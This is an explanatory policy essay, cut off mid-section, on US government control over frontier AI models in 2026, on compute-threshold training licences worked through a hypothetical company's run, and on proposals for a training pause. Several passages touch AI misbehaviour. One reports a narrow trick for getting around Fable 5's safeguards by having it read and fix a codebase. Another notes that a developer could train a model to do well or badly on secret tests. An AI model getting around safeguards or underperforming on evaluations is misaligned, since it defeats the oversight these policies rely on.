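AI companies also affect which security firms succeed when they choose who gets their strongest models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power in an industry where success used to depend mostly on talent, data and infrastructure. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day, while a smaller competitor did not. This does not show that the AI companies favour their friends, but they could do so without breaking any published rule.

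A rejected applicant has little recourse. Anthropic lets an organisation apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but Anthropic also decides the new application. It would be excessive to let every bug hunter who wants Defense Access appeal to outsiders, as British embryo researchers can. An outside appeal would be more appropriate for a security firm that could lose its clients without Red Team Access.

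The companies reply that they are trying to let in as many defenders as they safely can. OpenAI argues that attackers will soon have similar tools, so defenders everywhere need them first. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities, and it has since published criteria and opened applications to individuals. Both companies also earn money from each user they admit, so they usually have a commercial reason to say yes. This weakens the charge that they want to keep people out, but it also gives them a reason to be too lenient.

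AI companies may not control access in this way for long. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months of June 2026, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Defenders and attackers whom Anthropic had refused could then use another company's model. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work.

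## How far does the US government decide who gets the strongest models?

When Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026, it chose the users itself. By the end of June, the US government had approved a list of organisations that could use one of Anthropic's models and had asked OpenAI to show a new model to a small group before releasing it to everyone else. The administration says its review of new models is voluntary, while critics call it licensing.

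Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 came out in June, and the government restricted both within days of Fable 5's release. It did not restrict Claude Mythos Preview, which Glasswing's first partners had received in April. An article by lawyers on Mondaq mistakenly calls the April model Mythos 5, which makes it look as if officials waited two months to act.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending government computers, but Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a way to review AI models early.

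The review starts with a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

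Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. Some summaries, including one by S&P Global (2026), instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July, so a developer cannot work out on its own whether its model is covered. There is a good reason to keep the test problems secret, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, but it is less clear why the threshold must also be secret.

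Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The disclaimer applies only to that section. The order does not change the agencies' other legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Until further notice, the company had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, as The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported.

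The ban did not cover Americans, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq, and no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had deployed the public model to hundreds of millions of people.

Export controls usually apply to goods and technical knowledge that leave the country. Commerce could apply them to a single company because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately notify a firm, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for something other firms may still export freely. Commerce could also apply them to people inside the United States because the rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed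 export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, or an organisation incorporated abroad.

Anthropic now needed permission for something it had been free to do that morning, so officials who could refuse permission could also set terms for giving it. Lutnick relaxed the ban two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes his letter of 26 June, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". By then Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for both models.

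Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). DW reported that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security problems. He also wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another company could hardly check its own model against that standard.

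### Why officials acted

Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the problem was. Amazon had told the government that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, a British government institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards.

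Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the directive before a House committee in July. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Neither account establishes whether the trick was dangerous, because Anthropic was defending a product and Lutnick gave no specific reasons in his letter.

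Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the directive, because the rules do not require them to review "is informed" letters. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review export licence applications, so an application from Anthropic to serve a single foreign customer would have gone through more checks than the ban did.

### Foreign employees

The directive covered Anthropic's own staff. A researcher in San Francisco on a temporary work visa could not lawfully use the company's newest models without a licence, even to investigate the trick that had alarmed the government.

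The letter of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Read literally, this meant that for four days they could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

Anthropic's customers had a similar difficulty. Many firms build software that automatically sends requests to a model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that such a firm could be making a deemed export whenever a foreign employee or contractor used that software. The firm would have needed to know the nationality of every user, including people who did not know the software relied on Fable.

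### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the directive was weak, at least as applied to ordinary users. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, without seeing the model's weights or code. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress is also considering a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests its supporters think BIS can't do so already.

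Commerce could answer that enough access amounts to a release, because a rival laboratory can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce's argument would probably fail, because giving a foreigner a finished program is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

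The regulation Lutnick cited was also narrower than his directive. It concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he banned access for foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technologies. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

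The department has a better case where Anthropic's foreign employees work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights is probably a release. That part of its power could also matter most for training, because a government that can keep foreign researchers away from a new model's weights has some control over who can build the next one.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone in late June. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the launch to a small set of partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

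The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation, but OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Officials helped select users only if they could strike a company off the list, rather than just being told who was on it.

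The preview covered all three versions of GPT-5.6. One of them, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already widely available, so holding Terra back can't have kept much from attackers. Officials may have asked for all three to be included, or OpenAI may have preferred to launch them together.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reported that the company described it as a short-term step and objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

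OpenAI's delay lasted 12 days, and existing users lost nothing. Anthropic's public model became unavailable overnight and stayed that way for more than two weeks, and at first nobody could tell the company how long this would last. A developer comparing the two cases would have good reason to accept the next request.

### The NSA and CISA

The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models. Its director consults other bodies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. The order also requires CISA to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

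On 5 June Trump signed a separate memorandum on AI in national security. It directs the national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their professionals. This is more generous than the instruction for civilian defenders, who get help with access only where officials think it suitable. The order does not specify which agencies may use a model during the 30-day review, so a developer that gives "the Federal Government" access has not necessarily given it to CISA.

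A dispute between the government and a company can complicate this further. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration has gone to court to defend labelling the company a "supply chain risk". During the dispute, the Commerce Department was approving organisations to use Anthropic's strongest model.

### The framework nobody can read

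The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August, around the order's deadline, but had still not published it on 13 October. That day, Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. British officials had tested Fable's safeguards before its launch, so a rule on sharing could affect safety testing as well as sales.

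Some details, such as the cyber tests themselves, may deserve secrecy. But a small developer that has never met the officials can't prepare for a process it can't read about, and a company they refuse has no published rule to appeal to.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force was to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's job includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (SI stands for superintelligence), according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

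The Force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A 120-day clock that started when the Force adopted its charter would end in mid-February 2027.

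None of these reported tasks involves approving or forbidding a model. A laboratory that kept quiet about an incident would have more to fear from the Commerce Department, which has already shown it can cut off a model's foreign users in an evening.

On 3 December members of the Force met the six companies that had signed the voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. They set dates for some of its promises, the earliest at the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Force still relied on the companies' agreement in doing this.

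### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together let it set the standards for new models, decide who gets them early and choose when the public may have them. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He sees the directive as an implicit threat to every other developer.

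The steps look quite different one at a time, when the test is whether a developer was forbidden to act without permission:

| Step | What a developer could not do without permission | Licensing? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Nothing | No |
| Commerce directive, 12 June | Give foreigners Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Yes |
| Commerce letter, 26 June | The same, except for Mythos 5 and approved users | Yes, with a list that Lutnick could change |
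| End of controls, 30 June | Nothing | No |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June to 8 July | Nothing by law | No, a request that OpenAI accepted |
| August framework | Unknown, but voluntary under the order | Apparently not |
| Super Intelligence Force, from October | Nothing in its reported tasks | No |

For 18 days, the government formally required a licence for foreign access to two models from one company. The Congressional Research Service reads the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

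Conner's argument depends on what would happen to a developer that declined, and the best evidence of that comes from the administration. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the path in the order. Because a company that skips the review risks an export ban, the review is not voluntary in the ordinary sense, despite the order's disclaimer.

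The directive was not a punishment for refusing the review, though, because on 12 June the framework did not exist and Anthropic had already let the government test Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's experience gives other developers a reason to cooperate, but also shows that cooperating before a launch does not guarantee the model will stay available.

The threat is also more limited than a real licensing law would be, because it depends on a reading of the export rules that a court may reject and it covers only foreigners. Since June, Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. A developer that can identify its American users could obey the next directive without cutting off everyone. A ban would then do the company less harm, but officials might be more willing to impose one.

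All these steps concerned access to models that already existed. Anthropic had released Fable 5 before Lutnick wrote to the company, and OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready to launch when the White House offices made their request. Neither company needed the government's permission to train its model.

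## How would a licence to train advanced models work?

In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Wheeler recounts for Brookings. That year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework with a licence for advanced models, according to Smith. A compute threshold became the usual way to decide which models a licence should cover. This is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, among the sources for this approach. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, also used a compute threshold.

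The campaign group ControlAI proposes a strict licensing system in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would require one licence to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, another to run a large data centre and a third to build applications on a licensed model.

The bills of 2026 are milder. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. Large developers would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, but they would not need permission to train. The bill would instead license the private organisations that assess the very largest developers. The commerce secretary could, however, suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has championed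 licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

In September, senators were drafting a separate bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said the bill could become part of a package ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

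A training licence would require a developer to get the government's approval before training, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets a developer train unless the government steps in.

### One company's application

Suppose a country has turned the main proposals into a full training licence. A company called Tarn wants to train a model there using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the 10^26 threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

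Tarn rents its chips, so it first needs a data centre whose owner has a licence. Smith suggests this arrangement, with Microsoft as the owner and OpenAI as the tenant. Tarn's application then describes the planned model, the data, the amount of computation and the people who will have access to the weights.

Next, the licensing body checks security, because a thief could copy the weights before training finishes. RAND has defined five levels of security against such theft. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A licensing body that required level three that year would in effect have banned frontier training, while one that accepted level two would have licensed companies whose weights a criminal gang could steal.

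Tarn also submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear power plants also have to write them. Tarn's safety case has to be partly a forecast because the model does not exist yet. It sets out what Tarn expects the model to be able to do, how Tarn will test for dangerous capabilities, and how Tarn would shut the model down.

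A licensing system needs a definition of "safe enough". Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass that test while carrying a risk that most people would refuse. A fixed limit on risk would avoid this, but nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to tell whether a model is under the limit.

The licensing body can then approve the run, refuse it or attach conditions. Belfield compares this step to the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. It most resembles the British embryo licence, because the licensing body would judge a particular project as well as the people doing it.

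During training, Tarn regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model. Smith wants developers to test these copies at set intervals. If Tarn's licence required a test after every 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Tarn would run three tests during training and one at the end. If the halfway test showed that the model was unexpectedly good at breaking into networks, training could stay paused until Tarn had improved its security. These tests can miss abilities that appear only after further training.

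Tarn then needs permission to use the model internally. A company can use a new model for its own coding and research for months before releasing it, so a licence that covered only release would come too late to prevent some of the danger. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use in its safety frameworks and emergency orders. ControlAI would go further and forbid Tarn to let the model improve or develop other AI systems.

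Releasing the model needs another approval. If the tests do not show that the model is acceptably safe, Belfield would let regulators demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Regulators could approve offering the model through an API without approving publication of its weights, because publication cannot be undone.

By the time the licence comes up for renewal, Tarn may have changed the model several times, and outsiders may have found abilities that the tests missed. If the licensing body refuses to renew the licence, Tarn must stop using the model, but it still has the weights.

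### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) look to three American regulators for ways to approve AI models in stages: the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

| Product | Early decision | Later decision | Closest steps for Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | May trials on people begin? | May the drug go on sale? | Internal use, then release |
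| Aircraft | Is the design sound? | May the company manufacture copies? | Tests of the finished model, then release |
| Nuclear reactor | May the company build it? | May the company operate it? | Training, then internal use |

Nuclear regulation is the best precedent for a training licence because it begins before anything dangerous exists. But engineers can calculate much of what a reactor will do from its plans, while AI developers still discover new abilities in models they have already released. The licensing body would therefore know less about what it was approving when it let Tarn train a model than the nuclear regulator does when it lets a company build a reactor.

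Drug regulation deals better with this kind of ignorance. Companies learn what a drug does by giving it first to a few people and then to more, and they keep watching for harm once it is on sale. AI developers could widen access to a model in the same way. But unlike stopping a drug trial, which protects future patients, stopping a staged release does nothing about weights that someone has already stolen.

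An aircraft certificate covers a design, and each plane built has to match it. AI companies change their models much more often than aircraft makers change their planes. A licensing body would have to decide which changes need a new approval, and the FRONTIER Act leaves much of that question to later regulations.

### Working the threshold

A developer can estimate its training computation before it starts. A model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every active parameter, meaning every weight that it uses on that token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about

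6 × parameters × tokens.

Tarn's model has 500 billion active parameters and will read 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Tarn could avoid the licence by stopping at 33 trillion tokens, which would bring the total down to 9.9 × 10^25. The model would probably be only slightly worse. Any numerical threshold has this problem, and a licensing body can reduce it by looking closely at runs just below the threshold.

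Progress in algorithms is harder to deal with. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer needs a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability:

| Time after Tarn's run | FLOP for the same capability | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 year | 4.0 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
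| 3 years | 4.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

At that rate, a copy of Tarn's model would fall below the 10^26 threshold after two months. ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 would cover it for two years and three months.

A licensing body could lower the compute threshold every year to keep up. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. According to Belfield, training GPT-4, which was released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the licensing body would by then be reviewing every new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4. Many of those models would be harmless, and reviewing them would leave staff less time for the dangerous ones.

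Belfield wants the threshold to go up. The largest training runs keep growing, perhaps to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, and a fixed threshold would cover more and more of them. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to watch whoever is furthest ahead should rise with the largest runs. One meant to control a particular ability, such as helping someone to make a pathogen, should fall as that ability takes less compute to train, because the ability remains just as dangerous.

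Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise its threshold but not lower it, even though they would also have to consider more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

The Act counts all the computation that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts). Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by doing a modest first run and most of the training afterwards. But a small firm that downloads a model like Tarn's and makes a minor adjustment might also count as a frontier developer, because the original run counts towards its total. The definition also does not mention distillation, so a small model trained on a large model's answers could gain much of the large model's ability while staying far below the threshold.

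A law can base its requirements on the developer's finances as well as its model. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million. This exempts small firms, but it would also exempt a laboratory that spent $10 billion and had nothing to sell, because it would not have the revenue.

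Testing for the dangerous ability would be more direct than any of these measures, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A sensible approach would use the amount of computation to decide who must apply for a licence, and tests during training to decide what happens next.

A dishonest developer could still split a run among several data centres and report none of it. ControlAI's data-centre licence would partly address this by requiring owners to know who their customers are. It would apply to data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second, and a centre of that size would need 38 years to complete Tarn's run. The low limit makes it hard to hide a big run by splitting it among small centres, but it would also require licences for many data centres that could never train a frontier model alone.

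### What American law allows

American courts might treat some parts of an AI model as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program, and a federal court agreed that his code was speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which instruct a machine and are unreadable to humans. They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model. The Supreme Court has not ruled on these questions, so they advise lawmakers to assume strong protection.

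If speech is involved, a training licence could be a prior restraint, meaning that the government blocks speech before it happens. Courts nearly always reject direct bans of this kind. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, it had to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and it failed. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing what the magazine claimed was the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

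Licensing schemes have an easier time in court because they set conditions for speaking instead of forbidding it. Mark and Scher identify four safeguards that they need:

| Safeguard | How a training licence could provide it |
|---|---|
| Clear standards for approval and refusal | Publish the security level and the tests a developer must pass |
| A prompt decision | Set a deadline for each stage |
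| Review by a court | Let the developer appeal against a refusal |
| Burden of proof on the government | Make officials justify a refusal with evidence |

The last safeguard is hard to combine with a safety case, in which the developer must prove that its model is safe. A law could require the developer to supply the evidence and then require officials to explain to a court why that evidence was not good enough. The developer would have an advantage whenever the evidence was unclear, as it often would be before training.

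The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come close to meeting all four. The commerce secretary would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer requested one. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days unless renewed, and a federal court could review both. These orders would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Act had been law in June 2026, Lutnick could not have used that ground to cut off Anthropic's foreign users indefinitely.

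Courts would apply a stricter test to a licence that depended on the content of a model's output. A rule against giving instructions for biological weapons targets particular content, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrow and served a compelling purpose. Mark and Scher think the government could do so, because the Supreme Court has let Congress ban even peaceful training for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was near. They are less sure that a judge would accept loss of control over AI as a compelling danger, since it may seem too abstract.

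Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, matters most when the government takes a licence away. The Supreme Court held that Georgia had to give an uninsured driver a hearing before suspending his licence. An AI company could probably claim the same right, except in an emergency. Officials may seize diseased food before holding a hearing, and Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a dangerous model similarly.

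A company may also argue that it is entitled to a licence because it has already spent so much preparing a training run. Mark and Scher recommend that the law define when any entitlement begins, and that approval start as early as the design stage. They also prefer licences that expire. The Supreme Court has ruled that a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university did not renew it, and a developer whose licence had expired would be in a similar position.

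None of these safeguards helps if the agency lacks the authority to require a licence. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and AI licensing would surely be one. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the necessary power.

The nearest substitute is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Biden used for his reporting rules. Mark and Scher think it is too risky a basis for restrictions because its purpose is to increase supplies. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that argument, at least as an objection to the reporting rules. It suggests that the president could, in theory, use the Act to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met licensing conditions. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and the Institute thinks this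 use is unlikely.

A new agency would also have trouble keeping its rules current. A major federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment and another 90 days in review, not counting the time it takes to write. Over those seven or eight months, the computation needed for a given capability would roughly halve at the rate assumed for Tarn. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from these steps, but public comment is one of the few chances outsiders have to object before a rule takes effect. The FRONTIER Act keeps public comment, and any increase in its threshold would have to wait another 180 days.

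### Is it workable, and for whom?

Belfield expects regulators of frontier training to deal with only five to ten companies, each doing one or two such runs a year. Chipmaking is even more concentrated, with only one to three companies at many steps. Wheeler supports his warning about pirate AI with a leaked Google email that put the barrier to training and experimenting at "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop", but that may describe adjusting an existing model rather than training a frontier one. Belfield concedes that the case for regulating computation would be much weaker if developers found a way to train frontier models on scattered or ordinary computers.

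A licensing body also needs people who can judge a safety case, and most of them work for AI companies or universities. Smith suggests placing the body in the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls, or the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and supercomputers. ControlAI prefers an independent commission. All three would have to hire from the same small group of experts. The FRONTIER Act reduces the government's need for these experts by leaving the assessments to private verifiers, though the verifiers would need to find experts too.

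Wheeler also complains that licences enrich whoever already has them. OpenAI would have been among the first to qualify for the licence Altman proposed. Supporters reply that the cost of chips keeps newcomers out far more effectively than paperwork would, and that a start-up below the threshold would need no licence. This is convincing for very small companies but less so for one approaching the threshold, which would have to prepare its first safety case when its rivals had years of practice. Mark and Scher suggest basing the official tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety policies, because courts might then accept the tests as narrow, but this would make newcomers meet standards that their competitors wrote.

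As an alternative, Wheeler wants standards that apply to everyone. At the Federal Communications Commission, he enforced limits on radio signals that covered even a talking Tickle Me Elmo doll, and any company whose toy met them could sell it. A training licence could work the same way, with published requirements and no limit on the number of licensees. That would be fairer to newcomers, but it would lose the protection that comes from licensing only a few companies.

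A licence can stop Tarn from publishing its model's weights, but it doesn't affect weights that are already public. It also cannot stop others from catching up. With a fixed line of 10^26 and the assumed rate of progress, another developer could train a copy of Tarn's model after two months and publish it without a licence. A line of 10^25 would put that off for more than two years. The delay could be very useful if people spent it fixing software, preparing vaccines or finding better safeguards.

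An American licence would not bind a company that trains abroad, so Belfield proposes restricting access to advanced chips. Only countries whose rules had passed an international inspection could import them, and governments could refuse large numbers of chips to companies that broke the rules. He expects the institutions this requires to take years or decades to build. They would also have little influence over a country that could make its own advanced chips.

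## Who could keep training during a pause?

A pause is a temporary halt, voluntary or imposed, to training AI models beyond a stated level. Its designers must decide what stops, which activities are exempt, and who may carry out the exempt work. During the US funding pause of 2014–17, NIH exempted existing projects and the scientists who held the grants carried on, so officials never had to choose who would do the exempt work. If governments did the same for AI, the companies that already train the largest models would keep training.

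Safety research, the obvious candidate for exemption from a pause, is hard to separate from other AI research. For example, training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers. Some safety researchers also need a new model to study, so exempting their work could mean exempting the training run that produces that model.

The main proposals fall into four groups according to who could keep training. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would let nobody train above a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, would leave the work to today's frontier companies. *AI 2040*, a scenario by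 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, lets several companies continue under common rules. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), would reserve advanced AI for one international institution.

| Proposal | What stops | Exempt | Who may train at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | General models above 10^25 FLOP, above 10^12 parameters or likely to surpass GPT-4 | Narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images | Nobody, until developers can guarantee safety |
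| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Use of existing models, and narrow tools such as self-driving cars | Nobody |
| Amodei | Progress too fast for safety work to keep up | Training at a slower pace | Existing frontier companies, under shared standards |
| AI Futures Project | Very rapid progress driven by AI that does AI research | Slower progress, with the research published | Several companies in several countries |
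| MAGIC | All other advanced AI development | Narrow models | One international consortium |

### Nobody

Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller runs. The ban would start well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

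Owners would also have to use a monitored facility to house any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip manages about 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 16 of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24. With a limit this low, somebody with 16 hidden chips could skip the approval process for a small run but would struggle to finish a forbidden one.

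The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine any limit on computation. At the rate of progress assumed for Tarn, a run at the 10^24 limit could match DeepSeek-R1 within about 15 months. To enforce the restriction, inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

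PauseAI's October 2024 training limit refers to GPT-4. AI companies now sell models far more capable than GPT-4, so the limit would stop them from training replacements, even somewhat safer ones. PauseAI accepts that developers may never be able to guarantee safety, in which case the ban would be permanent. Its proposed international agency would also have to approve smaller training runs, perhaps for any model above a billion parameters.

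A ban with no exceptions is the easiest to check, since any large training run would violate it. It also gives no company a privilege to protect. But each company would gain a great deal by cheating while the others obeyed, and some safety research would stop. Amodei writes in his essay that a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying such weak models was like learning human psychology from bacteria, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, safety researchers could do years of useful work on existing models during a ban, though they could not study problems that appear only in more capable ones.

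Researchers would also go without the help of more capable AI. Some AI companies hope that their models will soon do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because an AI able to solve the problem may already be too dangerous to trust.

### One project

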